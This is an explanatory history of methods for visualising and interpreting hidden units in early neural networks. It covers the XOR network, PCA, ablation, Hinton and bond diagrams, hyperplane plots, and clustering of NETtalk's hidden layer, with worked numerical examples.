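# Visualising hidden-unit activity in neural networks, from early plots to current interpretability

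## Hidden units and what a plot of them can show

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing numbers through layers of small calculating elements called units. A training procedure, not a programmer, determines the steps of this calculation by adjusting the strengths of the connections between units until the outputs are right, or nearly right, for a large set of examples. The units between input and output, called hidden units, therefore take values that nobody chose. Since 1986, researchers have plotted these values and the connection strengths behind them to find out what a network has learned and how it works. The networks they plot have grown from a few dozen units to language models with thousands of units in each layer. At either scale, an accurate plot may not show how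 the network gets from its input to its answer.

### Units, weights and layers

A unit does one small sum. It takes the values of the units that feed into it, multiplies each by a weight (the learned strength of that connection), adds the products to a constant, the bias, and passes the total through a fixed curve. What comes out is the unit's activation for that input. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, wrote the total input to unit j as a linear function of the outputs below it:

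x_j = Σ_i y_i w_ji

Here y_i is the output of unit i and w_ji is the weight on the connection from i to j. The bias behaves like a weight from an extra input whose value is always 1, so it needs no separate treatment.

Most of the early experiments used the logistic function, or sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), as the curve. It squeezes any total into the range between 0 and 1. For example, σ(0) is 0.5, σ(10) is 0.99995 and σ(−10) is 0.00005. It never reaches either end, so Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained their networks towards targets of 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 0 and 1 in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a longer account from the same year. The bend in the curve matters more than its exact shape. If hidden units only computed weighted sums, a stack of layers would reduce to a single linear formula, and the network could compute nothing that direct connections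 from input to output could not.

Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville explain why some layers are called "hidden" in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of their 2016 textbook *Deep Learning*. The training examples specify what the output layer must produce for each input, but not what the layers in between should produce. Anyone who runs the network can print every activation in those layers, but the numbers come with no explanation of what they mean.

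For each input, a layer of n hidden units produces a list of n activations, called the activation vector. These activations are the coordinates of a point in activation space, which has one axis for each unit. Many inputs give a cloud of points. If the layer has two units, the cloud can be plotted directly on a page. Many visualisation methods exist to show the clouds of layers with too many units for a direct plot, such as a layer of twelve.

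A plot of a network's weights describes the network alone, because the weights stop changing when training ends. A plot of its activations also depends on which inputs someone chose, because activations change with every input. Rumelhart and colleagues printed one of each for a network that had learned two family trees. One shows the activity in every layer for a single question about one person's aunts, and the other shows the weights from 24 input units to six hidden units.

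A plot of a hidden unit's weights shows what could influence the unit, but not how often those influences occur or in what combination. Plotting its activations shows how the unit actually responded, though the connections that caused the response can't be identified from the plot. Weights are also harder to interpret in deeper layers, because they connect one unlabelled unit to another, whereas weights into the first hidden layer come from input units whose meaning is known.

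### Local and distributed representations

How much a single unit can show depends on how the layer represents items. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart described two kinds of representation in *Distributed Representations*, a chapter in the same 1986 collection as the longer account of back-propagation. In a local representation, each item has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many items. An observer can therefore read a local representation one unit at a time, but a single unit in a distributed representation gives only partial evidence about many items.

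Rumelhart and colleagues trained a small network with eight input units, three hidden units and eight output units. Each input pattern switched on a single input unit, and the network learned to switch on the matching output unit. The input and output codes are therefore local, with one unit for each item. The hidden code has to be distributed, because three units can tell eight items apart only in combination, as three binary digits can count from 0 to 7. The network found a code of this general kind, though it used intermediate activations as well as values near 0 and 1. A plot of any one hidden unit would show it on for several inputs that have nothing else in common.

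Hinton and colleagues also argued that units with broad responses can encode a feature precisely. In their scheme, each of n units comes on whenever a feature falls inside that unit's own zone of radius r in a k-dimensional space, and the zones overlap. They measured accuracy by the number of different activity patterns that appear as the feature moves a standard distance along a line. This number is proportional to n·r^(k−1), because the line crosses more boundaries when the zones are larger. For a feature with six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate. The scheme breaks down when many features fall close together in the same zones. When features are sparse, though, a layer can encode a feature more accurately with less specific units, which are harder to label one by one.

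Hinton and colleagues also expected distributed codes to be useful because they let a network generalise between similar patterns, which explains why so many later plots are about distance. If the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap, then changing the weights to store the fact that chimpanzees like onions also changes the effects of the gorilla pattern. Points that lie close together in activation space tend to have similar effects on the layers above, so a plot of which points are close gives at least a hint about how the network will treat them. In the same chapter, Hinton and colleagues warned against finding local codes too reassuring. Someone who has set every connection by hand easily believes that they understand the network, but Hinton and colleagues thought this understanding "can often be illusory" if the network's behaviour really depends on the whole pattern of interacting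 influences.

### The exclusive-or network, worked through

The standard small example is exclusive-or (XOR): given two binary inputs, output 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A single unit connected directly to the inputs cannot do this. James McClelland gives the short proof in *Training Hidden Units with Back Propagation*, a chapter of his handbook on these models. Let the unit come on when w1x1 + w2x2 exceeds a threshold θ. The four cases then require

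0 < θ, w1 > θ, w2 > θ and w1 + w2 < θ.

Both weights exceed θ, which is positive, so their sum also exceeds θ and the last condition fails. Geometrically, the four inputs are the corners of a square, and each class occupies two diagonally opposite corners. No straight line can separate the classes, which means they are not linearly separable.

Now add two hidden units and set the weights by hand:

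h1 = σ(20x1 + 20x2 − 10)

h2 = σ(20x1 + 20x2 − 30)

output = σ(20h1 − 20h2 − 10)

The two hidden units, h1 and h2, have the same weights but different biases. The total reaching h1 is −10 with no inputs on, 10 with one on and 30 with both on, so h1 comes on when at least one input is on. The totals for h2 in the same cases are −30, −10 and 10, so h2 comes on only when both inputs are on. The output unit comes on when h1 is on and h2 is off.

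| x1, x2 | h1 | h2 | Output | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.00005 | 0.00000 | 0.00005 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1.00000 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0 |

A plot of h1 against h2 shows the four inputs as three points. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) share exactly the same point, close to (1, 0), because both hidden units depend only on the sum x1 + x2. The other two inputs are close to (0, 0) and (1, 1). The output unit's total is zero along the line h1 − h2 = 0.5. The shared point is on one side of this line and the other two points are on the other, so a straight line now separates the classes. No later layer could recover whether x1 or x2 was on, but this task doesn't require that information.

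*Deep Feedforward Networks* has a version that uses a different curve, the rectified linear unit max(0, z), and it also maps the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) to a single hidden point. Both sets of weights were chosen by hand. Training rarely finds weights this simple, and it may find a different solution altogether. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on exclusive-or hundreds of times. One network they published had direct connections from input to output and a single hidden unit, which came on only when both inputs were off. That network gives the same answers as the one in the table, but a plot of its hidden activity would look completely different, so a network's answers alone don't show what its hidden units do.

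### Principal component analysis

A full plot of a layer with fifty units needs fifty axes, so drawing it on paper means choosing a two-dimensional view. The most common way to choose one is principal component analysis (PCA). Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, describe it as replacing the original variables with new, uncorrelated ones that successively maximise variance. Applying PCA to a hidden layer takes four steps.

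1. Record the activation vector for each of n inputs and subtract each unit's mean.
2. Compute the covariance matrix C. The entry for units i and j is the average, over all the inputs, of the product of their two centred activations. The diagonal holds each unit's variance, and the other entries measure how far two units rise and fall together.
3. Find the eigenvectors of C, the directions v for which Cv = λv. They are perpendicular to one another, and each eigenvalue λ equals the variance of the points along its direction.
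4. Sort the directions by eigenvalue. Component i accounts for a share λi / Σλ of the total variance.

A scatterplot of the first two principal components keeps as much of the variance as any projection onto a plane can. Shlens (2014) points out in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* that it is also the best reduced description if the aim is to reconstruct the original data with the smallest squared error, though that may not be the right aim.

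In the exclusive-or network, h1 averages 0.75 and h2 averages 0.25 across the four inputs. Each has a variance of 0.1875, and their covariance is 0.0625. The first principal component points along h1 + h2, with eigenvalue 0.25 and two thirds of the variance. The second points along h1 − h2, with eigenvalue 0.125 and the remaining third. The first component orders the points by how many inputs are on, which places the inputs that need the answer 1 between the two that need 0. The second separates the two classes cleanly. The output unit has weights of 20 and −20, so it depends only on h1 − h2, and keeping only the first component would preserve most of the variance but discard the combination that determines the output.

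Shlens lists among PCA's assumptions that large variance marks important structure, and he calls this assumption strong and sometimes incorrect. He also gives the example of a rider on a Ferris wheel, whose position depends only on the wheel's angle. PCA cannot recover the angle because it finds only straight directions. The components also depend on which inputs are chosen, even when the network stays the same. Without (1, 1) in the exclusive-or set, h2 barely varies, so the first component becomes h1 alone, with practically all of the variance.

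### Information, drive and use

A plot of hidden activity can help answer three questions: what information the activity contains, which inputs drive a given unit, and what information the rest of the network uses. It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

Activity contains a piece of information if an observer could work it out from the activation vector. The hidden layer of the exclusive-or network contains the number of inputs that are on, since h1 + h2 is roughly 0, 1 or 2. When only one input is on, an observer could not tell which one from the hidden layer. To find what drives a unit, an observer varies the input and watches that unit. In this network, h2 responds only to (1, 1). Neither finding shows what the output unit does with the activity. The output unit does not use h1 + h2, although an observer can read the count from it. Similarly,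 a unit whose outgoing weights are all near zero may show a clear pattern in a plot even though nothing downstream depends on it.

A causal test is needed to find out what the network uses. The test changes or removes an activation, runs the rest of the calculation, and measures the effect on the output. Ablation is the causal test that removes a unit or a direction, usually by setting it to zero or to its mean. Setting h2 to zero in the exclusive-or network leaves three of the four answers correct, but (1, 1) now gives 0.99995 instead of 0, so the role of h2 is to switch the output off for that one input.

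The result is starker for the two directions that PCA found. Fixing h1 + h2 at its mean for every input removes two thirds of the variance but leaves all four outputs unchanged. If h1 − h2 is fixed at its mean instead, the output is about 0.5 for every input.

Ablation can also give ambiguous results, even in a network this small. Setting h1 to zero makes the network fail on (0, 1) and (1, 0), because the output never comes on. Setting h1 to its mean of 0.75 instead gives an output of 0.993 for both of those inputs, which is right, and for (0, 0), which is wrong. Both tests show that the network uses h1, but they give different results for which inputs need it. This is partly because h1 never takes the value 0.75 normally, so the second test puts the network in a state that no input produces.

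### Why the questions arose in 1986

Before the mid-1980s, there was less need to plot hidden-unit activity. A reliable learning rule existed for networks without hidden units, but Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown in 1969 how much such networks could not do. They had also pointed out that no equally powerful rule existed for networks with hidden units. Some researchers therefore chose what the units between input and output should stand for, so they did not need a plot to find out. In the perceptron, the best-known early learning network, a person fixed the incoming connections of the "feature analysers" between input and output.

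Back-propagation changed this. The procedure compares the network's output with the desired one, works backwards through the layers with the chain rule of calculus to find how the error would change with each weight, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Repeated over many examples, it sets all the weights, including those into the hidden units. David Parker and Yann Le Cun had independently found variants. Rumelhart and colleagues observed that a procedure that determines when hidden units should be active in effect determines what they represent. The designers had to find out afterwards what the units represented.

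In the longer account, Rumelhart and colleagues asked what internal representations the system creates. They admitted that they had no definitive answer and reported surprise at what they had seen so far. One surprise came from parity, the task of deciding whether a string of binary digits contains an odd number of 1s. A network with four inputs and four hidden units solved it after 2,825 presentations of each of the sixteen possible strings. Its hidden units had become a counter, in which the number of units that came on equalled the number of 0s in the string, regardless of their position. The researchers had not thought of that solution before the network produced it. Because the network had only four hidden units, they could find the solution by reading a short table of activations.

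## 1986 to 1992: pictures of single hidden units and their weights

The network that learned two family trees had thirty hidden units and 576 weights, too many for a short table like the one that showed how the parity network worked. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986), which describes the family-tree network more fully, shows its weights as pictures instead, with a block of small rectangles for each hidden unit. The pictures show facts about the families that the input did not contain, such as each person's generation.

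### The family-tree experiment

One family tree contains twelve English people and the other contains twelve Italians. The trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart in the same position. Hinton broke the trees down into three-part facts, each consisting of a person, a relationship and a second person. With twelve relationships (father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece), the trees yield 104 facts. The network received the person and the relationship and had to produce the second person. Some questions have more than one right answer. Colin, for example, has two aunts, and the network had to switch on the output units for both.

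The input code was local, with one unit for each of 24 people and 12 relationships. Hinton chose this code to make the problem hard. All pairs of people are equally similar in it, so the input contains no information about anyone's age, sex or nationality.

The 24 person units fed six hidden units, and the 12 relationship units fed another six. Both groups of six fed a central layer of 12 units. The central layer fed a layer of six units, which fed 24 output units, one for each person. With only six units for 24 people, the code for people had to be distributed.

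Hinton suggested that the central layer could use such a code to make what he called micro-inferences. For example, one hidden unit might come on for old people, and another for relationships between people of the same age, such as husband and wife in these trees. A central unit that comes on when both are active could then help switch on the output units for old people. The same central unit can help with many facts, and lets the network make a sensible guess about a person for whom it has few facts. This would not work with random codes for the people, because no unit would come on only for the old ones.

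Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts and held back four. He ran 1,500 sweeps through the training set and changed the weights after each one. By the end, the network answered every training question correctly, with the right output units above 0.8 and all the others below 0.2. He repeated the procedure once from different random weights. One network got all four held-back questions right and the other got three. He judged these answers by a looser standard, with 0.5 as the dividing line, and they were less sharp than the training answers.

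Eight answers are a very small test, but they rule out the possibility that the network had only learned which people tend to go together. During training, the person in each held-back question had appeared with other people but never with the right answer, so any direct correlation between input and output favoured wrong answers.

### Reading the weights into the person units

In Hinton's picture, each of the six hidden units that represent people has a block of 24 rectangles, one for each incoming weight. A white rectangle means a positive weight, which pushes the unit's activation up, and a black one means a negative weight. The rectangle's area shows the size of the weight. By 1989 other researchers were calling this kind of drawing a Hinton diagram.

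Hinton put the English people in the top row of each block and each one's Italian counterpart directly underneath. Matching rows show that a unit does not respond to nationality, while one white row and one black row show that it responds to little else. Unit 1 responded mainly to nationality and most of the other units did not respond to it, so an English person and the Italian counterpart had nearly the same code. Unit 2 responded to generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and unit 6 responded to the branch of the family. The same weights would have been much harder to read with the people in random order.

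This picture shows more than what could influence a unit, because exactly one person unit is on for any question. If that person is p, every other term in the sum is zero, and the total input to hidden unit j is

x_j = Σ_i y_i w_ji + b_j = w_jp + b_j

The bias b_j is the same for every person and the sigmoid is an increasing function, so a larger weight means a higher activation. The block therefore ranks all 24 people, who are the unit's only inputs, by how strongly they activate it. Colin's rectangles in the six blocks together give a good idea of his code. Reading activations from single weights fails when several inputs are on together, because the activation then depends on a sum of weights that no single rectangle shows.

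None of the six units that encoded people responded to a person's sex. Hinton argued that the task did not require them to, because each of the twelve relationship words already fixes the sex of the answer (an aunt is female). One of the six units that encoded relationships was devoted entirely to predicting that sex. He expected that a word like "spouse" would have changed this, since a spouse's sex depends on whose spouse it is.

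Hinton did not remove any unit to see which answers changed, so we know much more about what activates units 1, 2 and 6 than about how the later layers use them. In all four test cases he illustrated, the output unit for the right person's counterpart in the other tree was also slightly active. This fits his reading of the codes, since such confusion would be expected if only a small part of a person's code marks nationality. It does not show whether the network needed unit 2 or unit 6.

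To make the weights easier to interpret, Hinton added weight decay, reducing each weight by 0.2% after every update. Over 1,500 sweeps, a weight that does nothing to lower the error shrinks to 0.998^1500, or about 5%, of its starting value. A useful weight settles where the error gradient balances the decay, so its final size indicates how much it helps. Without decay, Hinton needed only 573 sweeps to reach negligible error; the additional training made the network easier to read.

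Decay has a side effect that can mislead a reader of the diagram. It acts as a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, and sharing a job between two units lowers that penalty. If one weight w becomes two weights of half the size, the cost falls from w² to

(½w)² + (½w)² = ½w²

Hinton found that training sometimes produced two units with very similar weights, each half as large as a single unit would have needed. Two matching blocks in a picture of the weights may therefore represent the same feature.

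### Receptive and projective fields

The two hidden units of the hand-set exclusive-or network have the same incoming weights, but the outgoing weight is 20 for h1 and −20 for h2. A Hinton diagram of only the incoming weights would show two identical units, even though one switches the output on and the other switches it off.

Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, found the same problem in a larger network and drew a conclusion from it about the brain. Physiologists call the pattern of inputs that drives a cell its receptive field. In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had reported that single cells in a cat's visual cortex respond better to bars and edges at a particular angle than to spots of light. Researchers generally took this to mean that the cells detect object boundaries.

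Sejnowski and Lehky had described an earlier version of the network in their notes for the Society for Neuroscience's *1987 Short Course on Computational Neuroscience*. The network had to work out the curvature of a smooth surface from its shading. Its 122 input units, which imitated cells early in the visual pathway, fed 27 hidden units, which in turn fed 24 output units. Each output unit responded to a combination of how sharply the surface curved and in which direction. The training set contained 2,000 images of matte, curved surfaces lit from different directions. After about 40,000 presentations, the outputs had an average correlation of 0.9 with the correct values.

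Most of the hidden units developed receptive fields like those of Hubel and Wiesel's cells. Anyone recording their responses to bars of light would have called them edge detectors. But Sejnowski and Lehky had kept sharp boundaries out of the training images, so detecting edges could not have been the units' function.

Sejnowski and Lehky examined the hidden units' outgoing weights to find out what the units did. They drew each unit as a Hinton diagram with its incoming weights at the bottom and its outgoing weights at the top. The outgoing weights form a grid whose columns represent the direction of curvature and whose rows represent its size and sign. Some units' outgoing weights varied strongly between columns but little between rows, so these units provided information about direction. Others varied between the rows for positive and negative curvature, so they helped to distinguish convex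 surfaces from concave ones. A few units had circular receptive fields and appeared to carry information about the ratio of the two curvatures. Sejnowski and Lehky called a unit's pattern of outgoing connections its projective field, and believed that a unit's function became clear only from its outputs.

The result shows by counterexample that a unit's receptive field is not enough to establish what the unit does. It doesn't prove that the cat's cells compute curvature, and Sejnowski and Lehky claimed only that detecting boundaries was not the sole possible function. They had fairly good evidence for the labels they gave their own units, because the same types of unit appeared in many training runs from different random weights, whereas Hinton had printed the weights of a single network.

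They also had some evidence from removing units. The network needed only about 20 hidden units for full performance. The rest developed no pattern of connections, and removing them changed nothing. The Society for Neuroscience notes contain no matching test for the labelled units, such as removing the ones for convexity and counting the errors about convex surfaces. The notes do include the caveats that some receptive fields were irregular and that groups of units might together provide information that no single unit reveals.

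### Drawing the connections in place

A Hinton diagram gives each unit its own block, and the blocks need not be arranged to match the network's connections. To trace a path from an input through a hidden unit to the output, a reader must find the matching squares in separate blocks. Wejchert and Tesauro (1989), in *Neural Network Visualization*, therefore drew the weights on a map of the network. In their bond diagram, each unit is a circle whose area shows its threshold, the negative of its bias. Each weight is a triangle pointing from one unit towards the next. The triangle's length shows the size of the weight, and its colour shows the sign.

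Their best example is a network with six inputs and two hidden units that had to recognise symmetrical patterns, the ones that read the same in both directions. The bond diagram showed weights organised by mirror pairs, with the largest on the outermost pair and smaller ones on the pairs inside it. The reason for this arrangement is easy to work out. Suppose the two inputs in each pair have equal and opposite weights, with sizes of 4, 2 and 1:

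total = 4(x1 − x6) + 2(x2 − x5) + (x3 − x4)

The inputs are 0 or 1, so the hidden unit's total weighted input is zero for every symmetrical pattern and for no other. If all the weights were the same size, a mismatch in one pair could cancel a mismatch in another. A second hidden unit, with all the signs reversed, responds when the first unit's total is negative. With small negative biases, both units stay off only when the pattern is symmetrical, so the output unit can use their activity to detect symmetry. The pair with the largest weights varied between runs, depending on the random starting values.

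Wejchert and Tesauro also wanted to see how weights change during learning, which Hinton diagrams show poorly. They animated the bond diagram and saw that the signs of the weights into the hidden units settled early, while their relative sizes settled later. To show a longer stretch of training, they used a trajectory diagram. It draws each of a unit's six incoming weights as an arrow in its own direction, like the spokes of a wheel, and adds the arrows to get a single point. The point traces a path as training continues.

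In successful runs, the paths of the two hidden units either matched or moved in opposite directions. In failed runs, one unit usually followed a normal path while the other diverged early, with the wrong signs on its weights. Wejchert and Tesauro suggested starting the units in the right directions but did not report testing this. Their diagram reduces six numbers to two, so quite different sets of weights can appear at the same point.

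*Preliminary Research*, an undated project report from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, compares the bond diagram with its predecessor. People judge lengths more accurately than areas, which favours the bond diagram's triangles, but its biases and weights have different shapes, which makes them hard to compare. The report's main criticism is that a bond diagram does not show how active each unit is for a particular input, and without a concrete case it is hard to see how the network solves a problem or why it fails.

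### Hyperplanes

Instead of showing each weight separately, a hyperplane plot shows their joint effect on the input space. A unit's total input is zero along the boundary

w1x1 + w2x2 + b = 0

With two inputs, the boundary where a hidden unit's activation equals 0.5 is a straight line. The activation is above 0.5 on one side of the line and below 0.5 on the other. With three inputs the boundary is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane, the equivalent flat surface in a space with more dimensions.

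For the exclusive-or network, the lines are x1 + x2 = 0.5 for h1 and x1 + x2 = 1.5 for h2. They are parallel because the two units differ only in their biases. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) lie in the strip between the lines, where the output unit comes on. A reader can see the whole solution at once in this plot, but not in either kind of weight diagram.

The line doesn't show how sharply the unit switches. With weights of 20 and 20, the activation of h1 climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 across a band about 0.16 wide. Dividing both weights and the bias by ten leaves the hyperplane plot unchanged but widens the band to about 1.55, which is more than the diagonal of the square that contains all four inputs. The original unit behaves almost like a switch, while the rescaled one changes only gradually from one corner of the square to the other.

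During training, each change to the weights turns or shifts the line, so a sequence of plots can be shown as an animation. Pratt and Nicodemus (1994) made such animations in *Case studies in the use of a hyperplane animator for neural network research*. Researchers could already examine a network quantitatively, using measurements such as the error on the training set. Pratt and Nicodemus used animation to form hypotheses about how networks learn, which researchers could later evaluate on problems with more inputs. They reported that it led to new algorithms for trimming networks, for transfer (reusing what one network has learned to train another) and for training with positive examples only. Animations used this way don't have to be right about large networks, as long as someone later tests the hypotheses.

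The same method works one layer up if the hidden layer is small enough. Munro (1992), in *Visualizations of 2-D hidden unit space*, used networks with two hidden units, so the hidden space could be plotted on a page. He also let the hidden units range from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, partly because this spread the patterns further apart in the images.

### Size and depth

By 1992 there were enough of these techniques to fill a survey, *Visualizing Learning and Computation in Artificial Neural Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1992). Craven and Shavlik wrote that networks are hard to understand because they have so many real-valued parameters, and expected that viewing the parameters as pictures would help people understand how a network maps inputs to outputs. People used Hinton diagrams to see the purpose of each unit, bond diagrams to see how units work together, and hyperplane plots to see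 how the network divides the input space and how that division changes during learning.

The hope of understanding a network from pictures of its weights was reasonable for networks with a few dozen units. Hinton's blocks for the six person units contain 144 rectangles, and the diagrams of the shading network contain nearly 4,000. A layer of 4,000 units feeding another of the same size has 16 million weights. At one square millimetre per weight, their Hinton diagram would measure four metres by four metres.

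Bond diagrams become crowded sooner, because the triangles share the page with the units and cross one another. With more than about 30 weights, Wejchert and Tesauro's software was too slow for interactive use on an ordinary workstation, and they were already looking for other techniques for networks with tens of thousands of weights. Hyperplane plots only work for units with up to three inputs. Hinton's person units had 24 inputs, so each unit's boundary is a 23-dimensional surface, which can't be drawn.

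Depth made units hard to plot, a problem that more paper or faster computers would not have solved. In the exclusive-or network, the output unit's boundary is one straight line in the space of the hidden units, but two lines with a strip between them in the space of the inputs. Each further layer can bend and divide the boundary again, so even with two inputs a deep unit has no single line to plot.

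Weight diagrams are harder to interpret in deeper networks because hidden units have no labels. Craven and Shavlik avoided this problem by using knowledge-based networks, in which approximately correct rules determine the connections and starting weights. The hidden units have a known meaning before training begins, and they found these networks easier to interpret than conventional ones. The method requires existing rules, whereas the family-tree network was appealing because it learned to represent generations without being given that information.

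Hinton named the role of only four of the thirty hidden units in his family-tree network. All four are in the first hidden layer, three for people and one for relationships. He offered no labels for the central layer, where the person and the relationship are combined and where his micro-inferences would have to take place. In 1987 Sejnowski and Rosenberg grouped whole patterns of hidden activity by similarity in NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text. From 2009, researchers found a way to study units in deeper layers without reading their weights, by building inputs that excite them.

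## 1987 to 1990: grouping activity patterns by similarity

NETtalk had 18,629 weights, more than four times as many as the shading network. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) used hierarchical clustering instead of reading the weights one by one. This procedure turns a list of activation vectors into a tree.

### Building a tree by hand

Hierarchical clustering starts with each vector in its own group, then repeatedly merges the two closest groups until only one remains. The user has to choose how to measure the distance between two vectors and how to extend that measure to groups.

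The usual distance is Euclidean: square the difference in each unit's activation, add the squares and take the square root. Here are five made-up inputs to a layer with two hidden units:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Distance to B | Distance to C | Distance to D | Distance to E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.20 | | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
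| C | 0.45 | 0.20 | | | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.20 | | | | 0.40 |
| E | 0.75 | 0.60 | | | | |

For example, the distance from C to E is √(0.30² + 0.40²) = 0.50.

A and B are the closest pair, so they merge first, at a distance of 0.15. A and B are at different distances from C, so the next step requires a rule for measuring the distance from a group. Complete linkage uses the distance between the most distant members, which puts {A, B} at 0.35 from C. C and D are closer, at 0.30, so they merge next. E then joins {C, D} at 0.50, and {A, B} merges with {C, D, E} at 0.76.

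The tree shows each merge as a fork at a height equal to the distance. Cutting the tree at a height of 0.6 gives two groups, {A, B} and {C, D, E}. The order of the names along the bottom means little, because the two sides of any fork can be swapped without changing the tree. For example, B could appear next to E, although they are 0.64 apart.

Two other rules are common. Single linkage uses the closest members of the two groups, and average linkage uses the mean distance over all pairs. For these five inputs, the choice of rule changes the result:

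| Rule | Merges, with distances | Last two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Single linkage | A and B (0.15), then C (0.20), D (0.30), E (0.40) | {A, B, C, D} and {E} |
| Average linkage | A and B (0.15), then C (0.275); D and E (0.40); all (0.56) | {A, B, C} and {D, E} |
| Complete linkage | A and B (0.15); C and D (0.30), then E (0.50); all (0.76) | {A, B} and {C, D, E} |

The linkage rules disagree because the inputs form a chain with no obvious break, and each rule divides the chain in a different place. They would agree if the inputs formed tight groups with wide gaps between them. Hierarchical clustering builds a tree from any vectors, even random ones, so a tree alone doesn't show that groups exist. It is much better evidence of groups when its main branches stay the same under a different rule.

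Clustering has an advantage over a scatterplot of principal components because it uses distances in the full activation space, so a layer of 80 units is no harder to draw than a layer of two. However, the tree shows how far apart two groups are but not in which direction, so the reader can't tell which units make them differ.

### NETtalk's hidden layer

NETtalk read text through a seven-letter window and was trained to produce the sound of the middle letter. Each position in the window had 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries. These 203 units fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 output units. Twenty-one of the output units stood for articulatory features, such as the sound's position in the mouth and whether the vocal cords vibrate. The other five marked stress and syllable boundaries. The network's answer was the phoneme (an elementary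 speech sound) whose code made the smallest angle with the output vector.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg analysed a network that got 95% of phonemes right on 1,000 of the most common English words. A version with no hidden units levelled off at 82%, so direct connections from letters to sounds were enough to get most phonemes right.

The first picture, an activity display, showed the 80 hidden activations for one input as white squares in two rows of 40, with larger squares for more active units. It looked like a Hinton diagram, but the squares represented activations instead of weights. The published example used various words that all contain the vowel sound in "bet".

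On average, about 20% of the hidden units, or 16 of the 80, were highly active for a given input, and most of the others had little or no activation. The code was therefore between local and fully distributed. Many units were highly active only for certain letters, sounds or letter-sound pairings. A few had a clear role, such as one that responded only to vowels. Most took part in more than one regularity, so a single label would not have described them accurately.

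Sejnowski and Rosenberg suspected that the hidden layer was organised mainly by letter-to-sound correspondence, meaning a letter paired with its sound in a particular word. The "c" in "cat" and the "c" in "city" are two different correspondences. For each of the 79 correspondences in the training words, they averaged every hidden unit's activation over all cases of that correspondence, which gave 79 vectors of 80 numbers each. They then clustered the vectors using Euclidean distance and complete linkage.

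The tree separated vowels from consonants completely. Below that split, it grouped vowels mainly by letter and consonants by a mixed scheme that depended more on similarity of sound.

The network's behaviour supports the top split, between vowels and consonants. Early in training on a different text, a transcript of a child's speech, the network produced the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant. Once trained, it seldom confused the two classes. But the training targets may explain the split just as well. The output codes describe vowels by features such as height, and consonants by features such as "stop" or "nasal", so the hidden layer had to produce quite different outputs for the two classes. A tree of the output codes would have shown how much of the structure the designers had supplied, but Sejnowski and Rosenberg did not publish one.

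Averaging also hides variation. The patterns for individual words in two groups can overlap even when the group means are well apart, and a tree of means does not show this overlap. From 1988, researchers clustered averaged patterns for words in recurrent networks. In a tree from a later reading network, some exception words appeared in the wrong place.

### Different weights, nearly the same tree

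Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks that had started from different random weights. The final weights were completely different, and they could not find units in different networks with the same function. But the trees showed the same hierarchies, with some differences in detail. They concluded that a network's stable properties are in "functional groupings" of units, not in single units or connections. They thought the same might be true of the brain, in which case a detailed map of the connections between neurons in the cortex might not reveal how the brain works.

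Some simple geometry shows how the trees can agree when the units do not. Suppose two networks each have two hidden units and must encode two yes-or-no features:

| Features | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| neither | (0.30, 0.30) | (0.50, 0.22) |
| first only | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.78, 0.50) |
| second only | (0.30, 0.70) | (0.22, 0.50) |
| both | (0.70, 0.70) | (0.50, 0.78) |

In network 1, each unit signals one feature. In network 2, one unit responds to the difference between the features and the other to their sum, so neither matches a unit in network 1. The four points still form a square with sides of 0.4, because network 2 is network 1 rotated by 45 degrees. Rotation leaves every distance unchanged, and a clustering tree depends only on distances. The next layer can undo the rotation with different weights, so there is little reason to expect training to produce one version rather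 than the other.

Three networks are a small sample, and they used the same words, number of units and output code. Their agreement shows that the tree doesn't depend on the random starting weights, but it might still change with different training targets. Single units can also be consistent between runs, as in the shading network, where the same types of unit appeared repeatedly.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg also damaged a trained network by adding a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5 to every weight. Performance hardly changed, although the average size of a weight was only 0.8. Larger changes degraded performance gradually. This fits their view that no single unit or connection was essential. Because the test disturbed every weight at once, it can't show whether the groupings in the tree affected the network's output. A more specific test would have removed the difference between the vowel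 and consonant patterns and counted the resulting errors.

### A network without articulatory targets

Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, analysed a version of NETtalk with a different output code, which used one unit for each phoneme. The targets therefore contained no information about how a speaker makes a sound, so any articulatory structure in the hidden layer would have to come from something other than the targets. Hinton had chosen local codes for the people in his family trees for much the same reason.

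Rosenberg trained the network in ten passes through 16,000 dictionary words and tested it on 1,000 new ones. It got 90% of the phonemes and 49% of the whole words right. For each of 48 phonemes, he then averaged the activation of each of the 80 hidden units over the new words. He left out the network's wrong answers, though including them made no significant difference.

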